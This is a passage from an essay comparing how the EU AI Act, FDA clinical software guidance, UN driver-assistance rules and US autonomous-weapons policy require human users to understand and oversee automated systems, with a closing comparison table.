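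Article 13 does not clearly require reasons for individual results. The instructions need only describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a program that gives no explanations complies if deployers can interpret its rankings in some other way. The wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* is broader, as deployers should understand how the system works, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the deployer, so a rejected applicant may have a clearer claim to reasons than the recruiter who supervised the program.

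Article 14 deals with the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

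Unlike paragraph (c) of the aviation rule, Article 14 does not require behaviour to be predictable. A recruiter, for example, need not foresee how the program will rank the next applicant, but must be able to judge the ranking and reject it. In this respect, Article 14 is closer to EASA's guidance on learned systems than to the rule for conventional flight decks.

The second ability on the list, awareness of over-reliance, is the weakest protection. A provider could try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, but someone who knows about the risk can still rely too much on the system. *Article 14* does not require a trial in which overseers face wrong outputs, as crews do in a certification simulator. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to define "effective" oversight. It also names four countries, including Argentina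 and South Africa, whose laws already call for a human role in AI-driven decisions, though in looser terms.

Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a more concrete rule. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border work. Separate verification is important because two people who look at the same screen and discuss it may make the same mistake.

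The deployer has to find the overseer and, under Article 26(2), is responsible for the overseer's competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a page on the adopted text. The Act therefore divides the work between provider and deployer much as aviation divides it between manufacturer and airline. But it has no counterpart to the FAA's Flight Standardization Board, so the supermarket chain has to work out from the instructions what its recruiters must learn.

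The chain will usually also have to trust the provider's own assessment. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems are currently the only systems on the Act's high-risk list for which outside assessors need to be designated, so a firm that sells a program for ranking applicants checks its own compliance.

### How the Act reaches aviation

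Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. The Omnibus added this instruction to several more articles of the aviation regulation. It also clarifies that the Commission must respect aviation's technical features and leave its existing authorities and certification procedures in place.

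In its November 2025 proposal, EASA plans to start with the areas of aviation named in Article 108 and possibly extend the framework to others later. An applicant will therefore meet the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 as EASA translates them, and the phrase "taken into account" gives the agency some freedom in how it does so.

The instruction covers only safety components, and the Omnibus narrows that term. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The European Parliament and Council exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance. The manufacturer of the diversion adviser might claim that it only assists the crew. An authority could reply that helping to choose a runway for a damaged aircraft is not a matter of convenience. Whether the instruction applies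 again depends largely on how the manufacturer states the intended function.

### Later dates and missing standards

The Omnibus postponed these requirements for recruitment and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The provisions that amend other laws, including Article 108, have applied since 27 July 2026, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows.

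The European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows a recognised one is legally presumed to comply. Until the standards exist, phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" have no agreed measure. Aviation had the same problem with "intended function" before the guidance on § 25.1302, though applicants there could at least ask an authority about each project.

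Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. New aircraft rules apply to old designs in a similar way, but many software products change every few weeks. Providers and authorities will have to decide whether retraining a network counts as a significant design change, even though nobody may be able to list what the retraining changed.

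### Medical software whose basis a doctor can review

US law comes closer than the aviation rule to requiring reasons, though only as a condition for leaving software unregulated. In December 2016, Congress removed some programs that advise clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. In a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

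1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

A program that fails any of these remains a device, and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective.

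The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), first published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains the fourth condition. In one of its examples, a program takes a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and other details from the medical record and lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the clinical guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and reports any missing data. A kidney specialist can open the guidelines and check the match, much as a pilot can check the weather report behind a ranking of diversion airports.

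A neural network doesn't follow a written guideline that a doctor could look up. Suppose a developer trains one to rank arthritis drugs from a patient's age, diagnosis and test results. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the program, covering the general approach (it mentions machine learning as one possibility), the data and the results of clinical studies. The label might therefore state that the developer trained the network on data from 40,000 patients at 12 hospitals, and that specialists agreed with its first choice in 85% of test cases.

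That description would help a doctor decide whether the program suits the kind of patients she treats, but it would not explain why the network put one drug first for a particular patient. Yet the law refers to the basis of the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that the output also include relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, and writes that understanding how the logic was applied to the patient "will aid" the clinician. It does not say whether a network fails the test if it cannot show how its logic was applied.

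The guidance has become more lenient on this point. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that the 2022 version called for a detailed account of the program's logic, which developers of machine-learning systems would have struggled to supply. The new version accepts a summary of the general approach. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. The developer of the arthritis network can argue for exemption but cannot be sure of it, because the guidance is not binding and the statute's wording has not changed.

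This question does not arise for many opaque models, because they analyse scans or signals and so fail the first condition. They can still be sold as devices. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices has more than a thousand entries, most of them in radiology. The agency can review evidence of how well this software performs, and a radiologist does not have to be able to reconstruct the reason for each result.

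A program also loses the exemption if the decision it supports is urgent. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction. The FDA will also oversee alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reasons that people over-rely on automation more when they must act quickly. Covington points out that the agency has still not defined when a decision is time-critical.

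The developer initially decides whether its program qualifies, without applying to anyone. The FDA suggests that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". But a clinician who can review the basis for a program's recommendation may still not do it, or may do it badly, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a biased model suggests.

### Drivers who have had no course

A driver can buy or hire a car with assisted steering and use it the same day. Nobody has to train or check a licensed driver on the particular system, whereas an airline has to do both for a pilot moving to a new aircraft type.

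*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the terms for approving systems that can steer and control speed continuously while a human drives. It has been in force since September 2024 in the countries that apply it. The United States is not one of them because it does not take part in the UN agreement behind the regulation. The driver remains responsible throughout and must "permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance", according to the introduction reproduced by UNECE.

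To do this, a driver needs some idea of what the system may fail to do. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to explain the system's capabilities and limits in material that users can easily find, and forbids descriptions that mislead customers about either. The car must also display the system's status and let the driver override it at any time. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety case and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. Manufacturers must keep monitoring the system after they sell it.

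None of this shows what a particular driver believes. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought was safe to do while using five systems, identified only by name. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other name, including Cadillac's "Super Cruise", the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving.

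Those answers came from the general public. In 2022, Alexandra Mueller and two colleagues at the same institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which made a car self-driving. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The survey didn't observe their driving, but its results give little reason to think that ownership alone corrects the belief.

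In an experiment published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave 51 people a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Everyone then drove with it in a simulator three times over six weeks. The three groups' mental models became more alike and more accurate where the drives exposed the system's limits. People tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. These results suggest that a driver can read a correct manual attentively and still forget the one limitation that matters months later.

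The regulation compensates by requiring the system to check whether the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road, and to issue stronger warnings if not. This can keep a driver physically ready to act, but a driver can still look straight at a stationary lorry and assume that the car has detected it. The pilots who read "VNAV ALT" and did nothing had the same kind of problem.

Regulators may soon rely less on checking that drivers' hands are on the wheel and more on monitoring their eyes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal that would let systems stop asking drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The UN's working party was reviewing it for its May session. The proposal also covers the repeatability of algorithms that do not follow written rules, because an approval test on a track is weaker evidence if a learned system might respond differently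 to a slightly different approach.

### Weapons and their trained operators

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every shot.

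The interface requirements for autonomous weapons resemble those for aircraft. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Training must teach operators and commanders how the system's autonomy works, what it can do and where its limits are, under realistic conditions that include an enemy's attempts to interfere. Unlike the tailwind a pilot meets, an enemy will deliberately look for conditions in which the system behaves unexpectedly.

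The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which require "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how engineers developed it. These people need not be the operators. EASA similarly separates explanations for developers from explanations for users.

An accident in 2003 shows how much the content of training matters. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing its crew of two. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but mainly to recognise generic threats and trust the system, not to identify false alarms. The present wording on limitations and realistic conditions addresses this gap, but depends on each service to turn it into a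 course.

The military services must test their weapons in realistic conditions, and senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before use. Under the directive's guidelines, testers look for new operating states after a software change, and for changes in how the system moves between states. Heymann and Degani also start from a model of states and transitions, which suits a weapon with listed modes. Such a model is much harder to apply to a network that recognises targets, because retraining can change what the network recognises without adding a state.

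Some weapons do not need the senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The FDA, by contrast, treats urgency as a reason to keep software under its control. The department can argue that these weapons have a narrow purpose and that an operator can stop them, but an attack that leaves no time for human decisions also leaves an operator little time to notice a wrong target and intervene. Safety then depends mainly on the earlier tests.

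### The requirements side by side

| | Who must understand | What they must understand | Who must prove it | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight decks | Qualified crew | What the equipment will do, and how to intervene | Manufacturer, to an authority | Analysis, simulator trials, flight tests |
| EU high-risk AI | Deployer and assigned overseer | Capacities, limits and the meaning of the output | Provider, usually by its own assessment | Technical file and instructions, with standards still to come |
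| US clinical software exempt from device rules | Health professional | The basis of each recommendation | Developer, without prior approval | Labelling, and sometimes usability tests |
| Driver assistance under Regulation 171 | Any licensed driver | Limits, current status and their own responsibility | Manufacturer, to an approval authority | Safety audit, track and road tests, monitoring in service |
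| US autonomous weapons | Trained operators and commanders | Functioning, capabilities and limits | Military service, with senior review of some weapons | Realistic tests and training |

Requirements vary partly because of differences in user training. Aviation and military authorities can make a requirement depend on a trained user because they, or organisations they control, decide who operates the equipment. Car regulators cannot, so they regulate what a system may be called in marketing and where the driver looks. The AI Act falls in between, since it requires training for overseers but leaves the content to each deployer. The Omnibus also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so that organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, where before they had to ensure that staff knew enough.

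The time available limits how much a user's understanding can help. A doctor choosing an arthritis drug can read the evidence behind a recommendation, while a driver whose car drifts towards a barrier has perhaps a second or two to react. A pilot falls between the two, and can usually act on a condition learned beforehand but has no time to study how the system reached its decision. None of these regimes requires users to review a system's reasons in an emergency.

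What a field requires users to understand may depend most on whether the product can be tested beforehand. When the FDA has not reviewed a piece of software, it insists that doctors be able to review the basis of the software's recommendations. It is less concerned with doctors' access to reasons when it has reviewed the software. Flight decks, cars and weapons go through tests that someone other than the designer can inspect, and their users need to know how the systems behave and what their limits are. Most systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses are not examined by outsiders in this way, and the Act relies more on the overseer to interpret each result.

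This exchange is sensible for a specialist with time and a guideline to consult, but less so for the supermarket's recruiter, who may have 300 applications to get through, no agreed standard for her training, and no way to learn whether the applicants she rejected would have done the job well.
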